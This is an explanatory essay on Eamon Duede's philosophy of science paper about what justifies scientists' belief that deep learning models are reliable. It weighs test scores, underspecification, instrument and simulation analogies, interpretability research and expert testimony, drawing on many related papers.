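# Eamon Duede's "Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence": what justifies belief that deep learning is reliable

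## Duede's question, and why test scores do not answer it

Eamon Duede's philosophy of science paper *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022) asks what entitles scientists to believe that deep learning models are reliable. Scientists now use these models for predictions and classifications. Deep learning is the technique behind most current artificial intelligence, and a deep learning model is a many-layered mathematical function with a very large number of numerical weights learned from data. The paper appeared in *Synthese* in November 2022, in a special issue on philosophy of science in light of artificial intelligence. Duede was then at the University of Chicago and is now an assistant professor of philosophy at Purdue University with a joint appointment at Argonne National Laboratory. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy lists him among its visiting faculty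 for 2026–27 (CITP, 2026).

Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, and that the recent scientific literature bears this out. He asks whether their justification is of a kind that philosophers already know. The candidates are a good track record, the justification people have for trusting a scientific instrument, and the justification they have for trusting a human expert. He rejects all three and concludes that deep learning calls for a new kind of justification. The track record is the simplest candidate, and probably the one most scientists would name first.

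### Reliability, justification and opacity

A process is reliable to the extent that it tends to give correct outputs under the conditions in which people use it. A kitchen thermometer may be reliable in a kitchen but useless in a furnace. Justification is what entitles someone to hold a belief, and a true belief can lack it, as when a gambler guesses the winning horse. The best-known theory connecting reliability and justification is process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. On Goldman's view, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot show that the process is reliable. For example, good eyesight justifies a child's belief that there is a dog in the garden, though the child knows no optics.

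Duede asks the higher-level question of what justifies the belief *that the model is reliable*. A scientist who publishes a model's predictions will usually have to defend that belief to colleagues, and the obvious defence is that the model has been right before. Duede calls this a brute inductive consideration, an inference to reliability from past success alone, with no explanation of that success.

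Such an account is hard to give because deep learning models are opaque. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that bears on whether to accept its results. In 2020 the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency, the opposite of opacity. For a program that alphabetizes a list of names, algorithmic transparency is knowing the high-level rule it follows, such as splitting the list in half, sorting each half, and merging them. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency is knowing what actually happened on a particular run, including in the hardware.

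In one sense a trained network hides nothing. Anyone with the file can read off every weight and write out the sum that leads from input to output. But no programmer wrote the rule that those weights carry out. Training produced it, and scientists generally cannot state it in terms of galaxies or tumours or whatever the model is about, nor can they explain how the weights put it into effect. So in Creel's terms deep learning models lack algorithmic and structural transparency. (Interpretability research, which tries to find out how a trained model produces its outputs, aims at this gap.)

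The gap does no harm when someone can check the network's output by independent means, and Duede sets such cases aside. For example, mathematicians studying knots trained a network to predict an algebraic property of a knot from its geometric properties. It was right about 78% of the time, which persuaded them that the properties were connected. They proposed a connection, corrected it and proved a theorem, and the proof does not depend on the network. Mizrahi, in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, proposes a guideline based on the same idea: scientists should use black-box systems in the context of discovery, where they look for ideas, but not in the context of justification, where they defend them.

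Opacity becomes a problem when scientists take the output itself as a claim about the world. In some applications, they have little choice. In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato (2024) mentions safety-critical systems that have to act in real time, and compliance work, where somebody needs to know how many cases the model has missed.

### What a test score guarantees

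Duede quickly dismisses the track record of deep learning in general as a reason to believe that a model is reliable, and he seems right to. Nobody has a count of the failures, since researchers have little reason to publish models that did not work, and one laboratory's failed model is poor evidence about another's successful one. Scientists instead look at how a particular model does on a test set, which is a set of examples they held back during training.

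How much that score establishes is partly a mathematical question. Suppose the n test cases are independent draws from a single distribution, and nobody used them to build the model. Then, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With 10,000 test cases, the chance of a difference of two percentage points or more (ε = 0.02) is at most 2·exp(−8), or about 0.0007. The inequality does not depend on how the model works, so it holds even when the model is a black box.

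The conditions are easy to break. If a laboratory tries 100 models on the same 10,000 cases and reports the best, the ceiling must hold for all 100, which raises it to about 0.067. Scorzato describes a less obvious violation. Most research uses a few popular datasets as benchmarks, so a designer who has only read papers about a dataset may already have let it influence the new model.

The condition that matters most to Duede is that test cases and future cases come from the same distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the test as a kind of contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. The contract doesn't cover data from outside that distribution. Say a model is right on 98% of familiar cases and 50% of a new kind absent from the test.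 If the new kind makes up 20% of actual use, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 50% = 88.4%. Accuracy falls because the cases changed, even though the test was conducted honestly and the inequality still holds.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A model with a very good score may still not have picked up the right pattern, so it may not cope with even modest changes. Duede cites experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, as evidence of this. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

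Their simplest illustration uses an epidemic model instead of a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a person stays infectious. Many pairs of β and D give the same rate and so fit the early data equally well, but the peaks they forecast can differ by orders of magnitude. The pair a computer finds depends on the value of D from which the fitting starts.

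For deep learning, the team trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines things like the starting weights. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on the usual test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The small differences between copies on the usual test were practically useless for predicting which would do better on the corrupted images.

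They then took ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test. Two of them were equally well calibrated on the four familiar camera types but differed in calibration on the fifth. The same thing happened with genetic data, where the models were all linear. The team built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye by picking different members from clusters of near-duplicate genetic variants. All 1,000 did about equally well on British test data, but their results varied widely on participants classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135.

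On the pixelated photographs, the average copy lost some 56 points, while the typical gap between copies was two or three. Most of the loss came from the change in the images, which affected every copy, and the seed changed only how much each one lost. A change of conditions alone would therefore have been enough for Duede's purpose. Underspecification adds a narrower but still unpleasant problem, that two models may be impossible to tell apart by their test scores when only one is fit for use. In the arithmetic above, a twin model with the same 98% on familiar cases might score 90% on the new kind, and so 96.4% overall.

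These models date from 2020 and are small by present standards. The problem persists, but its size in today's biggest systems is less clear. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, gathered published results on medical imaging models that researchers had trained repeatedly with different seeds, and took one percentage point as a typical standard deviation between runs. They used this figure to simulate the comparisons that papers in the field report. A reader would need a difference of more than three points to be confident that one method beats another, and differences of around one point were highly likely to mislead whatever the size of the test set. However, their figures came from test sets of 16 to 188 cases, and they expect the variation to shrink on larger ones, except perhaps within subgroups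 of patients. They also studied variation in ordinary reported scores, which is milder than the divergence on unfamiliar cameras.

Other researchers also treat the problem as unresolved. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study of prostate cancer prediction, argues for stress tests that go beyond a model's ordinary performance. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) applies the point to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their designers intend. It argues that models with equally low error may solve a problem in qualitatively different ways, so good evaluation results are not enough to establish how a model will behave in new settings. Papers were still proposing remedies in 2026, including *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*.

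### Rare events

Duede also distrusts the score because data in many fields are fat-tailed. In a normal distribution, a value more than five standard deviations from the mean appears about once in 1.7 million draws. In a Cauchy distribution, one of Duede's examples, a value more than five units of scale from the centre appears about once in eight. The variance of a Cauchy distribution is undefined, and averaging does not help, because the mean of 10,000 draws is as erratic as a single draw. A test set may therefore include many unusual cases and still miss those to come. Duede argues that this leaves scientists unable to rule out that they have underestimated the risk.

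This needs a qualification that Duede does not make. Accuracy only counts answers as right or wrong, and Hoeffding's inequality holds for such counts whatever the distribution of the data. Taken together, rare cases will turn up in a large test about as often as they do in use, even if no particular kind of rare case turns up twice. Fat tails cause trouble when errors differ in size. A model that forecasts flood damage might be nearly right 9,999 times and then wrong once by more than all its other errors combined, and the average error on a test set is then of very little use. Scorzato has a similar worry about noise in the data: observation usually cannot determine a distribution that has no finite mean and variance, so we cannot simply assume that the errors are of a kind statistics can handle.

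### How far the argument reaches

Duede writes in his introduction that neither general nor specific track records can justify belief in a model's reliability, but when he argues the point, he concludes that scientists cannot rely *solely* on test performance. The evidence supports only this weaker claim.

Part of the trouble with Duede's argument is that it attributes the failure of brute induction to opacity. He reasons that scientists cannot establish the conditions and limits under which a model is reliable because they cannot examine the process inside it. But a test's guarantee does not require anyone to look inside the model. A hospital that keeps testing a model on samples of images from its own patients and cameras has good grounds for believing that the model is reliable there, however opaque it is. Even 287 labelled images, the number D'Amour and colleagues had from the unfamiliar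 camera, would be enough to estimate a model's accuracy on that camera to within about eight percentage points, at roughly 95% confidence. But these tests give the hospital no reason to expect the same accuracy with the next camera it buys.

Scorzato also holds that statistics alone cannot establish reliability, and applies this to the whole of science. A success rate carries over to new cases only if they resemble the old ones, and no amount of data can prove that they will. Physicists tested Newton's laws for more than two centuries before they found where the laws fail. If that is right, deep learning is not unusual in needing support beyond its test records, but traditional theories have more of that support. A traditional theory rests on relatively few assumptions, many of which researchers in neighbouring sciences have tested independently. Its users can normally state in measurable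 terms where it applies, and can withhold a prediction when a case falls outside those limits. Scorzato observes that hardly anyone states such limits for deep networks, because it is so unclear which features a network has learned to use. This difference supports Duede's complaint better than the general weakness of induction does.

It also raises the question of how wide a range of inputs reliability should be measured over. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, points out that virtually every machine learning model is unreliable when measured over all possible inputs. When researchers showed an image classifier vehicles in unusual poses, it got 97% of the poses wrong and labelled an overturned school bus a snowplow. Yet it seems we could still learn something from the classifier about a bus standing on its wheels. Buijsman proposes measuring reliability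 over a smaller range of inputs similar to the actual one and outputs with similar content, provided that success within the range is no accident. Software that guessed gender from photographs was right about 99% of the time for white men and 65.3% of the time for the group it did worst on. On Buijsman's account, it could justify a belief about a white man's photograph, and its poor results for other people would not count against that belief.

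If Buijsman is right, test scores do justify belief in a model's reliability on cases similar to those in the test. The difficulty is deciding which cases are similar. Roth and Tolbert argue that making predictions about many people at once eases the problem of which group to judge an individual by, but a statistical method still needs data from the population in question, and a new camera or clinic starts with none. Looking similar to a person is not a reliable test either. Researchers can change a classifier's answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice, often with a stated confidence above 99% in the new answer. Someone who knew which features the model was responding to could tell which new cases were enough like the old ones, but the score alone doesn't reveal those features, so opacity weakens the track record as evidence about new cases.

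## Instruments: Geiger counters, telescopes and simulations

A good track record is weak evidence about new cases when nobody knows what the earlier successes depended on. Yet scientists trust thermometer readings in places where nobody has used a thermometer before. Duede asks whether trust in a deep learning model could be justified in the same way.

Duede uses the word "instrument" broadly, to cover regression techniques, computer simulations and randomized controlled trials as well as telescopes. He divides instruments into two kinds. A physically mediated instrument works by a causal process that connects it to the world, such as mercury expanding with heat. A theoretically mediated instrument works by carrying out a procedure based on known principles, as a simulation does. Many instruments combine the two, and Duede says each component then needs its own kind of justification.

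The division has precedents, though neither matches it exactly. Harré (2010), in *Equipment for an Experiment*, separates instruments, which have a causal link to what they record, from apparatus, which models part of nature so that scientists can study it. But Harré's apparatus can be a physical object or even a living thing, so it is not simply a procedure. According to *Davis Baird*, Pitt's (2005) review of Baird's book, Baird distinguishes three types of instrument. Some are models, some reliably produce an effect, and measuring instruments, even thermometers, are hybrids of the two.

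### Devices that work by causes

Duede's main example of physical mediation is the Geiger counter. Its tube contains an inert gas with a strong electric field across it. When a particle of ionizing radiation knocks an electron off a gas atom, the field accelerates the electron into other atoms, freeing more electrons, which free still more. If the number doubled at each stage, twenty stages would turn one electron into about a million, enough charge for a circuit to detect. As long as the voltage is high enough, a particle that ionizes the gas will set off this avalanche, whatever the user believes about radiation.

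Physicists who understand the process also know when it fails. After each pulse the tube cannot respond for typically around a ten-thousandth of a second, so it misses some particles when the radiation is intense. A tube that registers 2,000 particles a second cannot respond for a fifth of the time, so the true rate is about 2,000 ÷ 0.8 = 2,500 particles a second.

But Duede does not require anyone to understand the process. Seventeenth-century astronomers could not explain how their lenses magnified, and Galileo kept improving his telescopes anyway. Alchemists tested for acids with litmus centuries before anyone had the concept of pH. Duede thinks such people need good reason to believe that a reliable, continuous physical process connects what they are studying to the instrument. Once they have found the conditions under which the process behaves consistently, by theory or by careful testing,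 the rest does not depend on them.

Testing seems to provide most of the justification for trusting the telescope. Martin Horky, who was present when Galileo demonstrated it in Bologna in April 1610, wrote to Kepler that it worked wonderfully on earth but deceived in the heavens. People could walk up to a distant tower to check what they had seen, but they could not do this with Jupiter. Horky worried, much as a hospital with a new camera might, that success on one sort of case may not carry over to another. Other astronomers answered him over the following months by finding Jupiter's moons with their own telescopes. Pointing out that light travels continuously from Jupiter to the eye would not have answered him.

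### A network attached to a sensor

Duede grants that electrons moving through a computer cause a deep learning model to produce its output. But he thinks the model depends on the computer only for speed. The model is a mathematical function, and anyone with enough time could work out the same output on paper. So the function, rather than a direct causal connection to the world, determines the output for a given input.

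But this is also true of part of an ordinary digital thermometer. Many contain a thermistor, whose electrical resistance falls as it warms. A chip converts the resistance R into a temperature T, often with the Steinhart–Hart equation, 1/T = A + B ln R + C(ln R)³. Engineers find the constants A, B and C by measuring the resistance at known temperatures and fitting the curve. Anyone could do the conversion on paper, yet we don't conclude that the thermometer has lost its causal link to the world. A network that reads retinal photographs has a similar link. Disease changes the retina, the retina changes the light that reaches the camera, and the resulting pixels determine the output. If testing within limits justified trust in the telescope, it is unclear why it wouldn't justify trust in this network.

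Duede answers in a footnote that scientists calibrate some physically mediated instruments by experiment, but that deep learning models are mathematical functions and not instruments of that kind. This only repeats the classification that the objection challenges. The thermistor's formula is also a mathematical function, and scientists set its constants by calibration.

Duede could have given a better answer, which is that calibration covers much less of a network's range of inputs than of a thermistor's. The thermistor formula has a single input, and resistance changes smoothly with temperature, so a formula that is right at 20 and 30 degrees will be nearly right at 25. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers. No practical set of test images comes close to covering the possibilities, and a network can be right about one photograph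 and wrong about another that looks identical. The causal chain that leads to a network's output may also start from the wrong feature of the image. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, mention models that learned to classify diseases from annotations in the margins of medical images.

Instrument makers have dealt with smaller versions of this problem. In *Encapsulating Knowledge*, Baird (1998) describes a spectrometer that Dow Chemical built in 1944 to analyse magnesium alloys. The readings from its light-sensing tubes varied greatly with exactly where the light struck them, until the engineers spread the light with a plate of ground quartz. Someone still had to check each tube, as Baird (2002) explains in *Thing Knowledge*, but after that, people making metal could rely on the tubes without knowing how they worked. The engineers had found and controlled the factor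 that upset the readings, whereas nobody has a complete list of such factors for an image network.

Goldberg (2017) argues in *Epistemically engineered environments* that our reliance on instruments depends partly on what we are entitled to expect of the people who design and manufacture them. A thermometer's maker can tell us the range over which it works, but this is much harder for the makers of a network that analyzes photographs.

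Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, also compares AI systems to instruments, but treats them as measuring instruments that learn. The designers of a traditional instrument specify in advance how observations correspond to a quantity, then calibrate the instrument against known standards. In a learned instrument, training produces this correspondence, so the choice of data and labels becomes part of the measuring procedure. Calibration may then show only how the instrument performs on one distribution of data. Two laboratories with nominally identical instruments may also get different results because of a difference in training that neither knows about. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026), Žliobaitė says we expect an instrument's readings to stay stable when conditions change without affecting the measured quantity. A retinal model does not meet this expectation if switching cameras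 changes its diagnosis of the same eye.

Žliobaitė cites Duede among philosophers who think AI may have an intermediate or hybrid role between instrument and agent. This reads Duede loosely, since Duede argues that neither role gives us the justification we need. But both think the usual safeguards are insufficient, and Žliobaitė explains better than Duede why calibration is one of them.

Moev (2026), in *Are the AI models used in science really models?*, argues that the networks used in most sciences are measuring instruments, not models. In one of Moev's examples, economists paid Indian farmers not to burn crop residue and needed to know who had burned it anyway. The evidence nearly disappeared within a few days, so they trained a program to find burn scars in satellite images. (They used a random forest, a different machine learning technique, but could have used a network.) For Moev,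 a detected scar is a reading, like the level of mercury in a thermometer, and the economists still had to assume that the farmer had caused the scar by burning residue. This describes well how scientists use such programs, but measuring instruments can be unreliable, so it doesn't explain why scientists should trust the readings.

### Simulating a double pendulum

Deep learning models look more like Duede's theoretically mediated instruments, and he spends more time on these. One of his examples is the simulation of a double pendulum, which is a pendulum hanging from the end of another. Suppose that the two rods have the same length l and negligible weight, and that each has the same weight at its end. Without friction, Newton's laws give two equations:

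2θ₁″ + θ₂″ cos(θ₁ − θ₂) + (θ₂′)² sin(θ₁ − θ₂) + 2(g/l) sin θ₁ = 0

θ₂″ + θ₁″ cos(θ₁ − θ₂) − (θ₁′)² sin(θ₁ − θ₂) + (g/l) sin θ₂ = 0

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles of the upper and lower rods from the vertical, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. One prime marks a rate of change and two mark an acceleration.

No general formula gives the angles at every later time, so a computer has to approximate them. It starts from known angles and speeds, works out the accelerations from the equations, moves the rods as if the speeds and accelerations stayed constant for a tiny time step, and repeats. This is the simplest version, Euler's method, and its error over a fixed period is roughly proportional to the step size. A more refined method, fourth-order Runge–Kutta, evaluates the equations four times per step, and halving the step cuts its error about sixteenfold.

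Mathematicians have proved these results and know when they apply. They also know that the pendulum's motion can be chaotic, so small errors grow exponentially. If errors grew tenfold every two seconds, an error of a millionth of a degree would reach one degree after 12 seconds, and starting with a thousand times more precision would add only six seconds. The person running the simulation can therefore estimate when it will stop being reliable. They can also check the calculated energy during the run, because a frictionless pendulum's total energy stays constant and any drift means something has gone wrong.

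Large simulations take far more steps than anyone could check. Two papers in the same 2009 issue of *Synthese* disagreed about whether computer simulation raises new philosophical problems. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) held that it does, because scientists now have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, and in many fields a theory of knowledge centred on human beings is no longer adequate for this. In *The Philosophy of Simulation*, Frigg and Reiss (2009) thought there was little or nothing new. They left it to mathematicians to determine whether the computer's answer is close enough to the true solution of the equations, and pointed out that scientists have to ask of any model whether its equations describe the real system. They gave the example of a double pendulum, whose equation we can solve without a computer only if the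 hinge is locked, although the symbols for angle and position mean the same when it is released.

Duede sides with Frigg and Reiss. He thinks it is acceptable that nobody can check a particular simulation run if scientists have good grounds for trusting the equations, the code and the numerical method. In Humphreys's terms, people could do the whole calculation by hand in principle, but nobody could finish it in practice.

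Real simulations are also harder to check than the pendulum. Frigg and Reiss accept the philosopher Eric Winsberg's point that scientists often cannot test the equations and the calculation separately. If the output disagrees with the data, either could be at fault, and if it agrees, two errors may have cancelled out. Scientists therefore benchmark, comparing the output of the whole package with known facts. So a complicated simulation rests partly on its track record, as a network does, and Duede's contrast between them is less sharp than he makes it. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Johannes Lenhard has since argued that simulation does need a new epistemology, because of a combination of features, including its opacity.

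### Knowing the arithmetic but not the principles

A process can be opaque because it is too fast for people to follow or because no explicit algorithm links its inputs to its outputs, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Humphreys's earlier book. The pendulum program is opaque only because it is too fast, but with a trained network, scientists also lack the high-level rule.

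Scientists know the arithmetic a neural network performs. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the result. In a pendulum simulation, scientists also know that a certain number is an angle and that its sine appears because of gravity, so they can ask whether the physics is right and where it stops applying. Nobody chose a network's weights to stand for anything, so scientists have no such principles to examine. Duede concludes that the justification for simulations does not extend to networks.

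Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, similarly argue that building machine learning models mostly does not depend on the theory of the field. The exceptions include networks whose designers build constraints from theory into their structure. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that there is a stronger case that these networks represent their subject.

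Duede overstates one part of the contrast. He says that if a procedure guessed the pendulum's states at random and happened to be right, we could never know that it was. But we could substitute the guessed motion into the two equations and see whether it satisfies them, which is much easier than finding a solution. Physicists could check a network's prediction of the motion in the same way, but there are no equations for checking a prediction about retinal disease.

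Regression is a harder case for Duede. He counts it as a theoretically mediated instrument, although a regression that predicts house prices need not implement any principle of economics. Its support comes from statistical theory. Training a network is also statistical fitting, but at present the same theory supports it only weakly. Grote and colleagues explain that success on the training data is a good guide to success on new data of the same kind if researchers restrict themselves to fairly inflexible functions, such as straight lines, which hardly change when one data point moves. Deep learning often searches functions so flexible that the theory gives no interesting guarantee, so scientists have to rely on the test set.

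The philosopher Emily Sullivan is less worried about what happens inside a network. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan compares networks with the simplified models that scientists already use, and argues that the main obstacle to understanding is a lack of evidence connecting the model to its subject. This evidence is fairly good for a network that detects melanoma, because dermatologists know independently that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. Sullivan later described networks as functioning like highly idealized toy models, which show how something could happen but not how it does. Moev objects that economists mostly use networks to predict and measure, not to provide such explanations.

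Sullivan is concerned with understanding and Duede with reliability, but the evidence Sullivan asks for is relevant to both. Dermatologists' knowledge of moles is a reason to think that a network could work at a clinic where nobody has tested it. They would still need to know that the network responds to the mole rather than to the ruler that doctors often place beside a suspicious one.

### Looking for rules inside networks

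If researchers could find the high-level rules a network follows, scientists could assess those rules as they assess a simulation, and Duede accepts that the network would then count as theoretically mediated. But he says there is no good reason to believe that networks contain rules people could understand. The interpretability methods he discusses are local, meaning they estimate how a small change to a particular input would change the output. For example, a saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect how a network classifies one photograph. Global interpretability would mean knowing the rule the network follows for all inputs.

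Duede is right that saliency maps do not provide this, and some do not even reflect what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. Random weights destroy what the network has learned, so a map that reflects this learning should change. Maps from some popular methods hardly changed, although other methods, including simple gradients, passed the test. These results discredited particular methods but had no bearing on whether networks contain rules. Duede also cites Leavitt and Morcos (2020), but they too criticize methods, mainly complaining that interpretability researchers rely on intuition instead of falsifiable hypotheses.

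Some scientists do look for hypotheses they can test. Data & Society's *Simulated Flies* (2026), a post based on ethnographic research, raises this question: if a model of fly behaviour seems to respond to a particular cue, can researchers change that cue for a real fly and see the shift the model predicts?

Two months after Duede's paper appeared, Nanda and colleagues described a network with a global rule that people can understand, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/113. Adding numbers then becomes adding angles, and passing 113 becomes completing a full turn. To combine the angles, the network uses identities such as cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb)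 − sin(wa)sin(wb). It then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is greatest when c is correct, and adds up the scores for a handful of values of w, called frequencies. The researchers confirmed this by deleting parts of the network's internal activity. The network failed when they removed the frequencies that the rule uses, but still performed well when they removed the others.

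So Duede's claim is too strong as a claim about networks in general. However, modular addition has a mathematical structure that researchers could recognize. It also has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone who only wanted to know whether the network was reliable could have tested them all.

Results for larger models have been partial. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its language models adds 36 and 59. Some internal components computed the approximate size of the sum while others computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. Some of the same components were active when the model had to add numbers in different kinds of text, so the finding extended beyond that one prompt. But the team had to trace one prompt at a time, and their method gave satisfying insight for only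 about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Lindsey says Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Duede's conclusion therefore still holds in practice for large models. They may contain rules that people could understand, but scientists do not have enough of those rules to assess a large model as they would a simulated pendulum.

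## Experts: a mathematician's word to a physicist

Scientists accept what mathematicians tell them, even though nobody can inspect a mathematician's brain the way they would inspect a pendulum simulation. People have long described AI systems as experts of a sort, so Duede asks whether our justification for believing experts could extend to deep learning models.

Duede follows the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, for whom belief in an expert's claim is justified by the process of expert reasoning behind it, not by the expert's character. Further information can still defeat this justification, such as the news that a drug company paid for the expert's opinion. Duede's argument therefore doesn't depend on whether we can trust a neural network. Many philosophers think that we can only trust someone who could mean well or badly and whom we could blame for letting us down, which rules out a neural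 network.

### Where the chain of authority ends

In Duede's example, a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist doesn't know enough about this area of mathematics to follow the proof, but knows that the mathematician wrote it and is well regarded, and that it passed peer review. Duede calls these facts higher-order reasons, meaning grounds for thinking that good first-order reasons exist. First-order reasons are the evidence and reasoning that directly support the claim, in this case the proof.

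Science needs higher-order reasons because nobody has time to check everything. But Duede quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who wrote in 1985 that "the chain of appeals to authority must end somewhere", and that it must end with someone who has the necessary evidence. Suppose the referees had approved the proof only because of its author's reputation, and that reputation came only from the approval of referees. The physicist would then have no good reason to believe the theorem, despite all the testimony.

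Duede overstates this when he says that only a direct evaluation of the proof can justify believing the theorem. Taken literally, that would make the physicist's belief unjustified, although Duede has just said that higher-order reasons contribute to the physicist's justification. He presumably means that somebody must have evaluated the proof. Requiring a single person to have done so may still be too strict, since one of Hardwig's examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it.

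To treat a deep learning model as an expert, we would have to assess its first-order reasons ourselves or have higher-order grounds for thinking that they are good. Duede thinks it is harder than it seems to show that a network has no reasons, so he grants for the sake of argument that it has them. Since the network is opaque, nobody can examine these reasons, whereas other mathematicians can examine the proof that the physicist can't. A developer's reputation or a journal's approval therefore gives us no higher-order grounds for thinking that the network's reasons are good.

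Duede argues that a saliency map could not supply the missing reasons. It matters less here that such methods are local, because we only want to know why the model gave one particular output. His first objection is that a saliency map leaves us to infer the model's reasons from how it would respond to slightly different inputs, and we do not normally work out experts' reasons by estimating how they would answer a different question. His second is that we lack principles for telling when the methods are reliable, as the experiments with randomized weights suggested.

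The first ground is the weaker one. An examiner may well ask a medical student whether the diagnosis would change if the patient were twenty years younger, and learn something about the student's reasoning from the answer. On the second, Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, grants that no single method is foolproof but points out that developers can combine several, for example by hiding the highlighted part of an image to see whether the model's performance drops. This seems most useful for finding bad reasons. If a map correctly shows that a network classified a mole by the ruler next to it, we know not to rely on that classification, but a map that highlights the mole still doesn't tell us what about the mole mattered.

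### Human reasoning is opaque too

In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people were holding automated decisions to a standard of transparency that human decision-makers cannot meet. Doctors and judges often don't know what swayed them, and the reasons they give may be rationalizations. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that in some situations we should demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. If Zerilli and colleagues are right, Duede may be holding a network to a higher standard than the mathematician.

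Koskinen (2023) offers the best reply on Duede's behalf, in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*. Scientists normally expect a public justification for a claim, rather than accepting the hidden workings of a colleague's mind as one. That justification need not resemble the thinking that led to the claim. The mathematician Henri Poincaré recalled that an important idea came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, though nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have prepared him for it. He verified the idea when he got home, and his readers could check the mathematics without knowing what had gone on in his head.

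This reply works well for mathematics, but it is hard to reconcile with Goldberg's account, which says the expert's reasoning process provides the justification. In Poincaré's case, the argument on paper provides it. On this view, a network's opacity matters only if nobody can produce an independent argument for its output. Koskinen thinks that often nobody can, and that an approximate analysis after the fact may be all we can get.

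Other experts are less like mathematicians. Peters imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. The neuroradiologist supports the diagnosis by pointing to amyloid plaques in a particular region and citing her training on thousands of scans and her record of accuracy. Peters argues that a network could in principle offer the same kinds of support if developers added explanation methods. But the neuroradiologist's training and record are higher-order reasons. Only the plaques are a first-order reason, and they count because doctors already know that plaques are connected with Alzheimer's. A highlighted patch on a scan is comparable only if it shows something doctors can recognize and assess.

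Another difference is that people can act on the reasons they give, as Peters argued in 2023 and again in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* (2024). A neuroradiologist who says she based a diagnosis on plaques can make sure to look for them next time, and her colleagues can complain if she doesn't. An explanation produced by separate software does not constrain the network's later behavior in this way, although Peters adds that developers can modify the network themselves.

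### Strange errors

Rathkopf and Heinrichs think that when an expert and an AI system disagree, we need to know what kinds of mistakes each makes as well as how accurate each is. In an example from their *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (2023), an oncologist who has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases says that a patient is eligible for chemotherapy, and an AI system that has been right in 990 of 1,000 says that the patient is not. If accuracy were all that mattered, we could ignore their reasons and should side with the AI.

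Rathkopf and Heinrichs borrow a thought experiment from Humphreys. A man called Roger is nearly always right about whether a photograph shows a cube, but once in a while he calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks that such a blunder should undermine our confidence that Roger's other beliefs about cubes are well justified. They call an error "strange" if it would strike people as radically wrong and it results from something in the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant. Strange errors can occur even when nobody has tampered with the input. Researchers have collected ordinary photographs that lead standard image classifiers to make wild mistakes.

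We can usually judge human experts without examining what kinds of errors they make, because we make similar errors and know roughly when to expect them. A doctor may misread a blurred scan, for example, so we ask for a sharper one. We have no such background knowledge about a network, so we learn less from its accuracy rate than from the same rate for a person, particularly about which answers to double-check.

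The chemotherapy example does not show this very well, however. Rathkopf and Heinrichs themselves doubt that a mistake can be radical when there are only two possible answers, as there are here ("eligible" or "not eligible"). We can also work out whom to believe. If the oncologist and the AI err independently, the AI alone is right in 0.99 × 0.05 = 4.95% of cases, and the oncologist alone in 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.95%. So when they disagree, the AI is right about 84% of the time. Knowing that the AI sometimes makes strange errors does not change this figure for patients who resemble those in the record, but it does make us less confident that the record will hold for unusual patients. A strange error may also do more harm than an ordinary one.

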